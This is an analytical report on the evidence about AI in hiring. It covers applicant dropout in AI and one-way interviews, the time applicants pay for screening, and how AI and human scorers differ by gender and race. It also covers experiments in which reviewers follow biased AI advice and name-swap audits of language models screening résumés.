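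To check whether the better applicants were leaving, the researchers trained a model on people who completed the interview and used it to predict how everyone else would have done. After they accounted for résumé scores and other traits, predicted performance had no clear link to dropping out. That is mildly reassuring, but the model could use only what micro1 knew about people who never answered a question, so it would miss any difference in ability that their applications did not reveal. In two earlier studies of online assessments, Hardy, Gibson and colleagues (2020, *Quitters would not prosper*) also challenged the common fear that the best applicants are the most likely to quit.

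The researchers then looked up 3,641 applicants on LinkedIn five months after the experiment began. Of those who had completed the interview, 22.4% listed a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who had not. Among those who completed the interview but failed it, the figure was 21.1%. The researchers suggest that people who complete the interview are looking harder for work. They might also be quicker to update their LinkedIn profiles, and some dropouts may have been content with their current jobs.

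An employer could treat completing the interview as a sign of motivation, but it would be a poor measure of ability and would penalise people who lacked a quiet room or objected to talking to a machine. The experiment did not ask people why they left.

The researchers attribute the low completion rate to the interview's length. However, Hardy, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Are Applicants More Likely to Quit Longer Assessments?*, studied 222,772 job seekers across 69 selection systems and found that longer assessments did not lose more applicants. Most people who quit did so within the first 20 minutes. Those assessments were not AI interviews, but the finding suggests that cutting Zara's interview to 15 minutes might not raise the completion rate much. The pipeline experiment offered only one interview length and no human alternative, so it cannot show whether length was the reason.

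### Who pays for the screening

To meet the AI route's strict threshold, candidates needed at least Mid-level ratings on all three technical skills and on soft skills, two years of relevant experience, and a score of at least 70% from the software that checks for cheating.

| Stage of the AI route | Applicants | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to the AI interview | 25,536 | 100% |
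| Completed it | 6,403 | 25.1% |
| Met the threshold | 287 | 1.1% |
| Shortlisted | 35 | 0.14% |
| Passed the final interview | 19 | 0.07% |

The 6,403 people who completed the interview spent about 3,200 hours on it if each took 30 minutes, or about 4,270 hours if each took 40. The researchers estimate 4,170 hours. None of these figures includes the time of people who gave up partway. Applicants spent 91 to 122 hours for each of the 35 places on the shortlist, and about 96% of the hours came from people who fell short of the threshold. Applicants on the résumé route spent a few minutes uploading a file.

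Recruiters saved far less time than applicants spent. The researchers estimate that recruiters' work fell from about 160 hours to 82, assuming that they review applications 200 at a time and stop once they have filled the 35 slots. At $55 an hour, the 78 hours saved are worth about $4,300. Applicants spent roughly 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved. Even at 30 minutes per interview, the applicants' loss exceeds the employer's savings in wages if their time is worth more than about $1.34 an hour.

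The employer also gets a better shortlist, which could be worth much more than $4,300, and an applicant with a weak résumé can show real skill. But the employer bears almost none of the burden of an extra interview, so it has little reason to invite only people with a realistic chance. About 1 in 183 people who completed the interview reached the shortlist. Screening first with a résumé scorer would spare many people an interview they had little chance of passing, but it would also exclude some who would have reached the shortlist by interviewing well.

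### Whom the new ranking favours

To find out which candidates would do better under the AI score, the researchers ranked everyone who completed the interview in the pipeline experiment twice, first by résumé score and then by AI score. They divided these people into three equal groups by how much their rank rose or fell between the two rankings. The third that gained most averaged 24.2 years of age, 2.7 years of experience and a résumé score of 72.0. The third that lost most averaged 27.0 years of age, 5.6 years of experience and a résumé score of 97.6.

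This pattern is partly arithmetic. Even a random score would tend to move people down from the top of the résumé ranking and up from the bottom, where applicants usually have less experience. The comparison shows who gains when an employer switches from one ranking to the other, but it does not show that the AI interviewer scores younger people higher than older people with the same skills. The average applicant was about 25, so the comparison also provides very little evidence about applicants over 40, who bring most American age discrimination claims.

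Younger and less experienced applicants were also more likely to list skills they could not demonstrate. An AI interview may therefore help this group on average, even though a larger share of its members would fail to demonstrate skills they listed. The World Economic Forum article reported a modest gain for women as well but gave no figure.

Older micro1 records give better evidence that the interview is most informative about junior applicants. The researchers used records of 4,372 people who had applied for 183 roles and had both an AI interview and a final human one. They trained two models on half of these records to predict the final result. One model used the résumé score and basic facts about the applicant and the role, and the other also used the AI's ratings. They tested both models on the other half.

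Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who passed above a randomly chosen person who failed. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. For junior roles, the AI ratings raised the AUC from 0.616 to 0.794. For all other roles, they raised it from 0.776 to 0.857, a gain less than half as large. With the AI ratings, the model predicted results for junior applicants about as well as it predicted results for other applicants without the ratings.

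These records include only people whom a recruiter had already advanced, often because they did well in the AI interview, so they cannot show how well the ratings would sort a full pool of applicants. Some recruiters may also have told hiring managers what was in the AI report, which would make the ratings look more predictive than they are.

### Interview results and job performance

Neither experiment measured how well anyone did the job or how long they stayed. Success meant passing another interview, which gives the AI interviewer an advantage over a résumé scorer. Both interviews may favor a programmer who explains code fluently over one who writes excellent code but explains it badly. PSG's retention figures are a better test of hiring quality in this respect, though they compare AI interviewers with human ones.

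The LinkedIn data do not provide the missing evidence. micro1 reports that almost 40% of finalists from the AI route had a new job after five months, 17 percentage points more than finalists from the résumé route. With 35 people in each group, that is a difference of about six people. Most employers interview people before hiring them, so the new jobs may reflect the same talent for interviews. Some finalists may also have got the job that the experiment was filling.

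The researchers expect smaller gains for senior, leadership and specialised roles, where employers can already learn a good deal from a long work history. Technical jobs also suit this kind of interview, because many questions about JavaScript have right answers. The judgement of a dispatch supervisor such as Joanne Pruitt would be harder to grade.

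## A trial of recorded interviews scored by AI

PSG and micro1 both used software that talks with applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. It tested one-way interviews, in which nothing answers the applicant, so it is direct evidence about attrition and AI scoring but only indirect evidence about AI interviewers that hold a conversation.

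### Five questions and no reply

From April 2024, the researchers advertised real openings for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They rejected nobody based on a résumé, and randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The researchers invited another 2,535 to a one-way interview and 94 to a live Zoom interview with a person.

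The one-way interview had five questions, including one about how the applicant had handled a stressful time. Applicants had a minute to practise each answer and up to two minutes to record it. The Zoom interviewer read out the same questions and had instructions to stick to them, so the live group got no follow-up questions either.

The trial's registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (Avery, 2024), says the interviews ran on Hirevue's platform. About half of the one-way group recorded video and the rest recorded only audio. The researchers also told about half of each group that AI would assess their answers, and the other half that the hiring team would. This separates applicants' reactions to AI scoring from their reactions to the recorded format.

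### Who stopped applying

| Next step | People invited | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| One-way audio, hiring team to score | 653 | 44% |
| One-way audio, AI to score | 643 | about 42% |
| One-way video, hiring team to score | 598 | about 39% |
| One-way video, AI to score | 641 | about 36% |

On average, 85% clicked the link, 68% completed a live interview and 40% completed a one-way interview. Clicking a link takes seconds, so some of the 45-point gap between clicking and completing a one-way interview reflects the effort of doing any interview. The 28-point gap between one-way and live interviews is a better measure of how many applicants an employer loses by using the recorded format.

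According to the registration, the live group might be too small. With 94 people, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 77%, though even 59% is far above 40%. The estimated reduction in continuation from live interviews also grew, from 9% in *Who is Deterred by Automated Screening Tools?*, a preliminary abstract by Avery, Ip and colleagues, to 20% in the 2026 paper.

Telling applicants that AI would score them lowered completion by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the recorded format. An AI interviewer that responds to applicants might lose fewer of them, although three quarters of the people invited to micro1's interview, which was of this kind, did not complete it.

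One-way interviews deter the most qualified applicants, as the paper stresses, but at about the same rate as everyone else. An employer would lose more than half of its applicants overall, including more than half of the best ones. Among people in the top tenth of résumé scores, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed a one-way interview, a drop of 47 points. The drop was larger, from 89% to 36%, for the most experienced tenth, who had at least 14 years of relevant work.

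Men and women were about equally likely to click the link, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely to complete a one-way interview, which left the pool about 5 points more male. The evidence that the format caused the gap is borderline (p = 0.055). The researchers found no similar pattern by race, and the gap between men and women did not depend on whether AI or people would do the scoring.

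Three of the four researchers had previously found a much stronger reaction to AI scoring. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci invited 726 applicants for a web developer job to type answers to five questions. Telling applicants that AI, rather than a hiring team, would assess them raised women's completion rate by 18 points and lowered men's by 13. In a separate survey, women in technology expected more bias from people than from AI. The later trial included far more women and did not reproduce the effect on completion rates, so employers should not count on attracting women by telling applicants that AI will score them.

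### Why people left

To find out why applicants drop out, the researchers ran a vignette experiment, in which people respond to an imagined situation. They recruited 606 Americans with relevant skills who said they would apply for one of the jobs. Half read an invitation to a one-way video interview, and the other half read one for a live interview. Participants then rated how likely they were to complete the interview on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.0 in the one-way group and 8.8 in the live group.

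The one-way group thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% in the live group, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. The two groups expected similar wages and effort. Comfort with technology did not significantly predict who would complete the interview.

The researchers' regression shows roughly how much each belief matters. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with a 0.38-point higher likelihood of completing the interview, and each extra percentage point of applicants believed to be invited was associated with a 0.011-point lower likelihood. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the groups gives 0.46 points for fairness and 0.15 for competition, which together account for most of the 0.76-point gap in likelihood.

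The fairness figure is only a correlation, and people may call an interview unfair because they don't want to do it. The evidence on competition is stronger, because the researchers also varied it at random. People told that the employer had invited 3% of applicants averaged 8.5, while those told it had invited 75% averaged 6.5. The same problem could easily arise with AI interviewers, which also make it cheap to invite everyone. The researchers suggest that employers select more strictly before the interview and tell applicants they are doing so.

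### The same interviews, scored twice

Hirevue's AI tool and four professional recruiters independently scored the completed one-way interviews, regardless of what the applicants had been told. Both used a five-point scale and the same criteria, which were communication and one other skill for each question, such as adaptability. The main analysis covers 1,019 people.

The tool scored interviews with a regression, not a chatbot. It converted each transcript into numbers, partly with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and used those numbers to predict the score that trained human raters would give. It was trained on their ratings of about 125,000 interviews.

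On average, the AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 below. It scored under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.19 above white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 below. These differences changed the shortlists:

| Top quarter according to | Women | Under-represented minorities |
|---|---|---|
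| Résumé scorer, all applicants | 44% | 29% |
| Recruiters, completed interviews | 37% | 30% |
| AI tool, completed interviews | 52% | 37% |

The share of women was 15 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlist than on the recruiters', and the share of under-represented minorities was 7 points higher. The gaps were larger in the top tenth, at 21 and 12 points. But the top-tenth comparison is uneven, because so many applicants tied on the recruiters' scores that the recruiters' top tenth and top quarter contained the same people.

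The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters heard the applicants and, in the video interviews, saw them. Recruiters might have produced a different shortlist from transcripts alone. The trial had no group of recruiters who worked that way, so its results cannot separate the effect of who judged from the effect of what they could see and hear.

The tool's design may also have contributed. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues describe how Hirevue builds a scoring model from the same components. Training penalizes the model for differences in average scores between demographic groups, and two psychologists choose how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps. If the trial used this model, as the matching descriptions suggest, that design choice may partly explain why women scored higher with the tool than with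 recruiters. Four of the study's five researchers worked for Hirevue, and one of them, Josh Liff, also gave feedback on the trial paper.

### Predicting who found a job

About a year after the applications, the researchers found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. Of those who had completed a one-way interview, about 44% had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one. The difference was 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores and 5.4 points for the same applicants' résumé scores.

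Avery and colleagues describe the AI scores as generally at least twice as predictive as either alternative. In the standardised results for this outcome, however, they are about 1.8 times as predictive as the recruiters' scores and 1.3 times as predictive as the résumé scores. The AI did much better than the recruiters at predicting which unemployed applicants would find work (7.9 points against 1.2), although that analysis covers only about 300 people. It also predicted who held a senior job, but many of those people may have been senior before they applied.

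The résumé and interview scores seem to contain different information. When the researchers put both into one model, the AI interview score was still worth 6.8 points and the résumé score 5.1. This supports using an interview score alongside a résumé score rather than instead of it. But even with the recruiters' scores added, the model explained only 3% of the variation in who got a new job.

As with micro1's LinkedIn data, getting a new job may reflect a talent for interviews. Some of the new employers may have used Hirevue's tool or one like it, in which case the AI scores would look accurate partly because other employers relied on similar scores. Liff and colleagues instead compared scores with performance on the job at five organisations and found a modest average correlation of 0.24.

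### Three patterns in the recruiters' scores

The researchers offer three explanations for why the recruiters predicted less well. All of them rest on the work of only four people.

First, the recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days. Scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off, and rose again in the evening. Scores given later in the day also predicted new jobs less well. The AI's scores for the same interviews showed no such pattern. The time of day should not affect software, so this mainly confirms that the stronger applicants did not happen to come up at particular hours.

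The second explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer influences how recruiters judge later ones. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding the later scores steadily improved the AI's predictions but barely improved the recruiters'. However, the recruiters' later scores were just as closely related to one another, so the recruiters may instead have formed a general impression from an applicant's voice or manner. Shuffling the order of the answers would help distinguish this from anchoring.

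Employers could reduce this problem without using AI. The people who rated interviews to train Hirevue's models scored one applicant's answer for a skill, then moved on to a different applicant's answer for the same skill.

The third pattern is compression, or using only part of the scale. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4, while the AI spread its scores more widely. Compressed scores produce ties, and an employer with ten places cannot use them to choose among forty people with the same score.

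### When format and scoring work against each other

The one-way format deterred more women than men, while the AI scorer favoured the women who completed it. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a company that wants a shortlist of 100. It invites them all to a one-way interview, and 190 women (38%) and 215 men (43%) complete it.

If the scorer then selects women and men at the same rate, the shortlist has 47 women and 53 men, so women lose three places to attrition alone. If it selects 30% of the women and 20% of the men, the shortlist has 57 women and 43 men, so the scoring more than makes up for the attrition. If it selects women at 0.84 times the men's rate, the shortlist has 43 women.

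The net effect on women is their completion rate relative to men's multiplied by their selection rate relative to men's. Women complete the interview at 0.88 times the men's rate (38 ÷ 43), so the scorer has to select them at about 1.13 times the men's rate to offset this. Judging by the shares on the trial's top-quarter shortlists, the AI selected women at about 1.5 times the men's rate and the recruiters at 0.84 times. The AI's shortlist therefore had more women than the résumé scorer's, even after attrition, while the recruiters' shortlist had fewer.

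The share of women on the shortlist also depends on its length. If the invented company advances all 405 people who complete the interview, 47% of them are women, whatever their scores. This may explain why *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*, an earlier abstract on the trial by Avery, Ip and colleagues, found that one-way interviews made shortlists more male than résumé scoring did, especially when people did the scoring. Those shortlists appear to have included more than half of the candidates, so scoring could do less to offset attrition.

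## Laboratory studies and surveys of applicants and recruiters

The field trials show who dropped out and who got an offer, but much less about how applicants experience an AI interview or how closely recruiters review its output. To find out, researchers have run mock interviews and hiring exercises, read online forums and asked people about their own experiences. Because no job is at stake in a mock interview, these experiments are better evidence that a reaction exists than of how strong it would be in real hiring.

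### An interviewer with a face

Unlike résumé scorers, some AI interviewers appear on screen as an avatar, an animated figure with a realistic face. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) tested whether applicants react to the avatar's apparent race and sex. They recruited 228 people in the UK, Germany and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the results of 215, all of whom identified as black or white and as women or men. HeyGen, the company behind the avatars, provided software credits but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

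Each participant applied for an imaginary customer support job. A black or white, male or female avatar asked four questions and could ask for clarification or follow up on very short answers. Most interviews took about three minutes. In a recorded video, the same avatar then rejected every participant with the same message.

Before the rejection, participants rated their trust in the interviewer at about 5.5 out of 7, whether or not the avatar resembled them. Afterwards, they rated the fairness of the outcome on a scale from 1 to 5.

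| What the avatar shared with the participant | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Neither race nor gender | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Both | 2.92 |

Participants who shared only one trait with the avatar gave fairness ratings about 0.28 points lower than the rest, a small difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Those who shared both traits felt as fairly treated as those who shared neither, so resembling the avatar did not in itself make the rejection feel worse. On average, participants disagreed that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment, but less strongly when the avatar was of another race (2.19 out of 5) than when it was of their own (1.82).

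The evidence for these two effects is fairly weak. Their p-values are 0.030 and 0.027, and the researchers measured about a dozen outcomes, so neither effect would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The pattern is also hard to explain, because if people simply favoured their own group, a full match should get the best ratings and a complete mismatch the worst. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed signals lead to closer scrutiny, but they did not test this. An earlier experiment they discuss, which used pre-recorded avatars, found no overall effect of the avatar's race or gender.

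The experiment had only one face for each combination of race and sex. This matters little for the table above, because each face was a full match for some participants and a partial match or a mismatch for others. It is a bigger problem for the finding that participants trusted the black avatars slightly more than the white ones, because they may just have liked those two faces.

Since everyone got the same rejection, the different fairness ratings do not reflect different decisions. In the Technical University of Munich press release *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, Enkelejda Kasneci, one of the researchers, says that people may perceive AI as unfair even if its developers have avoided bias. Applicants may also perceive a biased AI as fair, since they can't see each other's scores.

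### Applicants who expected a conversation

Many applicants now come to interviews having already talked to a chatbot. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) studied how this experience affects reactions to one-way interviews, which employers often describe as AI. They collected 18,285 posts, comments and replies from 11 Reddit forums from January 2023 to March 2025. They also interviewed 17 people who had been through such interviews, 14 of them students.

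Five of the 17 said that employers' emails used phrases such as "our conversational platform", which led them to expect advanced technology. Some applicants imagined something like ChatGPT that would build on their answers. Instead, they got a fixed list of questions, sometimes with an avatar or a few stock phrases on the screen.

Much of the anger was about speaking without getting a response. One interviewee preferred "a smart bot over a rude recruiter any day" but described the one-way interview as performing to nobody. A Reddit user who had done many AI interviews likewise thought people were rejecting one-way video, and had no objection to AI itself. An AI interviewer that replies to applicants might therefore avoid some of these complaints.

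But an AI interviewer's replies can backfire. Several applicants found automatic encouragement hollow, including one whose system said "you're doing great" after every question. In the avatar experiment, one participant was surprised to be rejected after the interviewer had praised their answers. These are only individual remarks, but they suggest that if an employer's AI interviewer compliments everyone to keep them talking, rejections may be harder to accept.

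The Reddit data cannot show how common these views are, because they vary so much between forums. In a forum for people critical of work, 44% of the relevant entries were about disrespect and 9% expressed acceptance. In a careers advice forum, the figures were 14% and 26%.

Sakib and colleagues then built their own one-way interview and tested six versions on 180 people, 30 per version. Three versions let participants edit their answers, re-record them, or do both. Editing made people feel more competent and more in control. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made it harder to decide what to do. The other three versions gave encouragement, evaluation, or both. Participants found encouragement supportive and evaluation helpful but distant, while the combination was sometimes unclear. With groups this small, the study could have missed modest differences.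 It also measured how participants felt, which may have little to do with how well an employer would judge them.

### How people behave in front of software

An interview can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, whereas a résumé is finished before software scores it. In their review of earlier research, Sakib and colleagues report that people in AI interviews tend to speak less, show fewer expressions and make less effort to manage the impression they give. They also report that applicants are less deceptive in one-way interviews than in live ones, though neither human raters nor AI can detect deception accurately.

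If software makes applicants terse, it could penalise people who would have spoken freely to a person. But PSG's trial suggests the opposite for live conversations, since its AI interviews had more of the language features that recruiters reward. The format may explain the difference. Sakib and colleagues attribute the restrained behaviour largely to stress, uncertainty and the absence of cues from another person, and an AI interviewer restores some of those cues by responding.

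One of the 17 interviewees, whose first language was not English, put on an American accent because he expected the software to misunderstand his own. Another described masking an accent as stressful in itself. Applicants who have to make this effort are not tested under the same conditions as everyone else, even if the questions are the same.

The avatar experiment also tested for changes that participants might not report. The 152 people with eye-tracking data focused more on the avatar's face when its race differed from their own. The emotional tone of their answers varied only slightly between the groups, so a system that scores transcripts would have had little difference to detect.

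### What applicants say and what they do

News reports in November 2026 described widespread hostility to AI interviews. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reported that people with jobs were avoiding companies that use them. A week later, Hale (2026), in *It would make me think twice about applying*, reported that workers were pushing back at companies that insist on them.

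People who have just finished an AI interview are more positive. In the avatar experiment, about 73% said they would do another one, and 61% found AI interviews acceptable for hiring. But Lau and colleagues asked these questions before the rejection, and they paid participants for an interview that had no consequences. Anyone who strongly disliked webcams or AI could also have skipped the study.

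Real applicants have tolerated AI more readily than headlines suggest. At PSG, 78% of those who chose an interviewer picked the AI. In the trial of one-way interviews, telling applicants that AI would score them had little effect on completion. Far more people dropped out at micro1, but it offered no human interview, so it is unclear how many were avoiding AI.

These findings can all be true because the trials counted only people who had already applied. Someone who sees an AI interview mentioned in a job advertisement and decides not to apply never appears in the data. People with jobs can also be choosier than most applicants for entry-level call-centre work. Sakib and colleagues cite research in which mentioning AI interviews in an advertisement made employers less attractive and people less inclined to apply. That research still measures only intentions, but an employer could test whether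 fewer people actually apply by mentioning the AI interview in a random half of its advertisements and comparing the number of applications.

Applicants usually can't tell whether an employer uses a résumé scorer, so scorers are much harder to boycott than AI interviews. Applicants may object more to AI interviews partly because they can see that part of automated hiring.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

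Most sellers promise that a person makes the final decision. A press release from the University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The figure appears to come from Resume Builder, a résumé-building company.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection such a reviewer offers by giving 528 Americans on Prolific a résumé-screening task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded the research. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white men and two of them men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unsuitable, which helped to hide the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying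 attention.

Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with three kinds of simulated AI recommendation. Neutral advice favoured neither group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as three real language models had in the researchers' simulations. Some participants saw biased advice that mostly fitted common stereotypes about race and status, while others saw biased advice that mostly went against them.

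Participants had to choose three of four suitable candidates, two from each group, so they always chose both from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates were the majority of those chosen, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI advice | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
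| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured each group at about the same rate as the AI did. Their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's when its bias was severe.

For high-paid jobs, participants given advice severely biased towards white candidates chose about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without advice, the ratio was about 0.99. The task's rules made any ratio below 0.5 impossible, so participants came close to the most unequal result they could produce. The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were white.

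Following the advice was easy to justify, however, because the candidates were about equally good and nothing in their résumés gave participants a strong reason to disagree. Participants also saw moderately biased advice on only one shortlist, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment does not show that a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on the software's advice. But résumé scorers are often most influential when many applicants look alike on paper, as they did at micro1, where one in eight had the top score.

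The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake. Hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis, but few participants are likely to have screened résumés for a living. Wilson and colleagues also removed 345 of 2,300 trials because participants had chosen the unsuitable candidate, and another 429 because of an error in how often the software recommended each group.

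### What made reviewers less biased

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, here those associated with race and with social status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. According to the university's press release, bias fell by 13% among those who took the test first.

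Taking the test first changed how participants' choices differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs. This interaction was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was, so the results for each group are tentative. In high-paid jobs, Black and Hispanic candidates tended to do about 13% better when participants took the test first. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that participants favoured them about 13% less for low-paid jobs, which is less stereotypical but doesn't help Asian applicants for those jobs.

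The test may also have done nothing to stop people from following the AI. The researchers found no significant sign that its effect depended on the AI's advice. The test seems to have shifted participants' choices in general, so an employer should not rely on it as a defence against biased software.

Having a low opinion of the software did not protect participants much from its bias either. In high-paid jobs, those who called the advice poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates when the advice strongly favoured the other group. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it fitted familiar stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. People may be able to resist a bias they recognise, though this too comes from an exploratory analysis.

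Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies calling for a person in the process do not deal with this problem. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight is one such policy. The experiment supports this concern about résumé recommendations, but it did not test advice based on an interview.

### AI that shapes the evidence

Recruiters can at least see an AI recommendation, but Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, found that AI can also influence a decision much earlier. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring, for about an hour each. They recruited 19 of the 22 by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn. Because of how the participants were selected, the interviews can show how AI affects recruiters' work, but not how often it does so.

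The recruiters overwhelmingly said they were in control. One insisted that his team did not use AI for "real decisions" in hiring. Yet his team used AI to turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring rubrics, which he said needed little work. The team once used an AI-written rubric without noticing that its seventh item did not belong. Nobody had asked the candidates about that item, but it still affected their rankings.

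Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot followed her instructions. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" in such cases, because it sets the conditions under which a person later decides.

An AI interviewer has more of this influence than a résumé scorer. A recruiter who distrusts a résumé score can read what the applicant wrote, but even a full interview transcript contains only answers to the questions the AI chose to ask. If the AI never followed up on Joanne Pruitt's remark about running a shift, the missing detail will look like a gap in her experience.

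Taking AI out of hiring would not necessarily make it fairer. Several recruiters said they found AI-polished résumés so hard to trust that they now relied more on gut instinct, "vibe checks" and a sense of who would fit the company's culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias.

### Whether anyone reads the transcript

In principle, a transcript allows a much better review than a score does, but only if someone reads it. A reviewer can see whether the applicant answered the question, whether the software misheard and whether the grade makes sense.

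There is very little evidence on how often recruiters check AI summaries against the interview transcripts. One of the 22, who pastes AI summaries of his interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the transcript, but that is one person's impression. He had conducted those interviews himself, so he could have spotted a mistake in the summary. When AI conducts the interview, nobody at the company has heard the applicant, so if nobody reads the transcript, the summary goes unchecked.

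Employers have a strong reason not to read interview transcripts, because reading them takes so long. Even if a recruiter could read each transcript in 15 minutes, reading all 6,403 from micro1's pipeline experiment would take about 1,600 hours, roughly 20 times the researchers' estimate for all of the recruiters' work on the AI route. Reading only the 287 transcripts that met the threshold would take about 72 hours, but would miss applicants whom the software had wrongly marked down. A recruiter can skim a résumé in a minute or so, so a résumé score is quicker to check, although a résumé offers less information to check it against.

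Recruiters do not always defer to an AI interview. At PSG, they relied less on interview scores when AI had conducted the interview. But they had given those scores themselves, so this does not show how they would have treated a score from the software. An experiment like Wilson and colleagues' could test that by giving professional recruiters biased interview scores with links to the full transcripts, and recording how many transcripts they opened.

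A transcript that nobody read at the time can still help an applicant who later challenges a rejection, as long as the employer keeps it and the applicant can get it. For routine decisions, employers could log how often recruiters open the transcripts of applicants the software has marked down, and how often they overrule its score. A recruiter who almost never does either adds little to the software's decision.

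## Bias and reliability audits of résumé scores and interview scores

If reviewers tend to follow an AI's recommendations, biased or unreliable scores can affect hiring decisions. A bias audit tests whether a score changes with an applicant's race, gender or another trait that should not count, and a reliability audit tests whether the same application gets the same score twice. Most published audits concern résumés, and most test general-purpose language models with instructions the researchers wrote, rather than the products employers buy.

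### Résumés with the names changed

Economists developed the correspondence audit to test human employers. In the largest American audit, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Language models are easier to test, because a researcher can submit the same résumé thousands of times under different names.

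Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) put 80 names, signalling Black or white men or women, on real résumés and had three models rank the résumés for jobs in nine occupations. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names in 8.6%.

A statistically significant advantage can still be small. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) went back to the data to measure the size of the gaps. For one of the models, they compared how many white men and Black men reached the top 50 of each ranking. The impact ratio, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, averaged 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and 55% of the rankings fell below it. Only 21% fell below a threshold of 0.67. Because the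 lower rate could belong to either group, these ratios show how uneven the shortlists were but not how often Black men were the disadvantaged group. Some of the unevenness is also due to chance, since choosing between the two groups at random would rarely split 50 places evenly.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found a different pattern in newer models. For 6,007 real American job postings, they invented 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. They used fourteen models to decide, yes or no, whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows six of the models.

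| Model | Released | Applicants passed | White pass rate minus Black | Pairs in which only one passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

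GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations. But their older generation is a single model, and it rejected very few applicants, passing 91% of them.

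The size of the gaps depends on the measure used. GPT-3.5-turbo passed about 92% of white names and 90% of Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejected Black names roughly a quarter more often than white ones. The largest gap in the study was between men and women. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79, which would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

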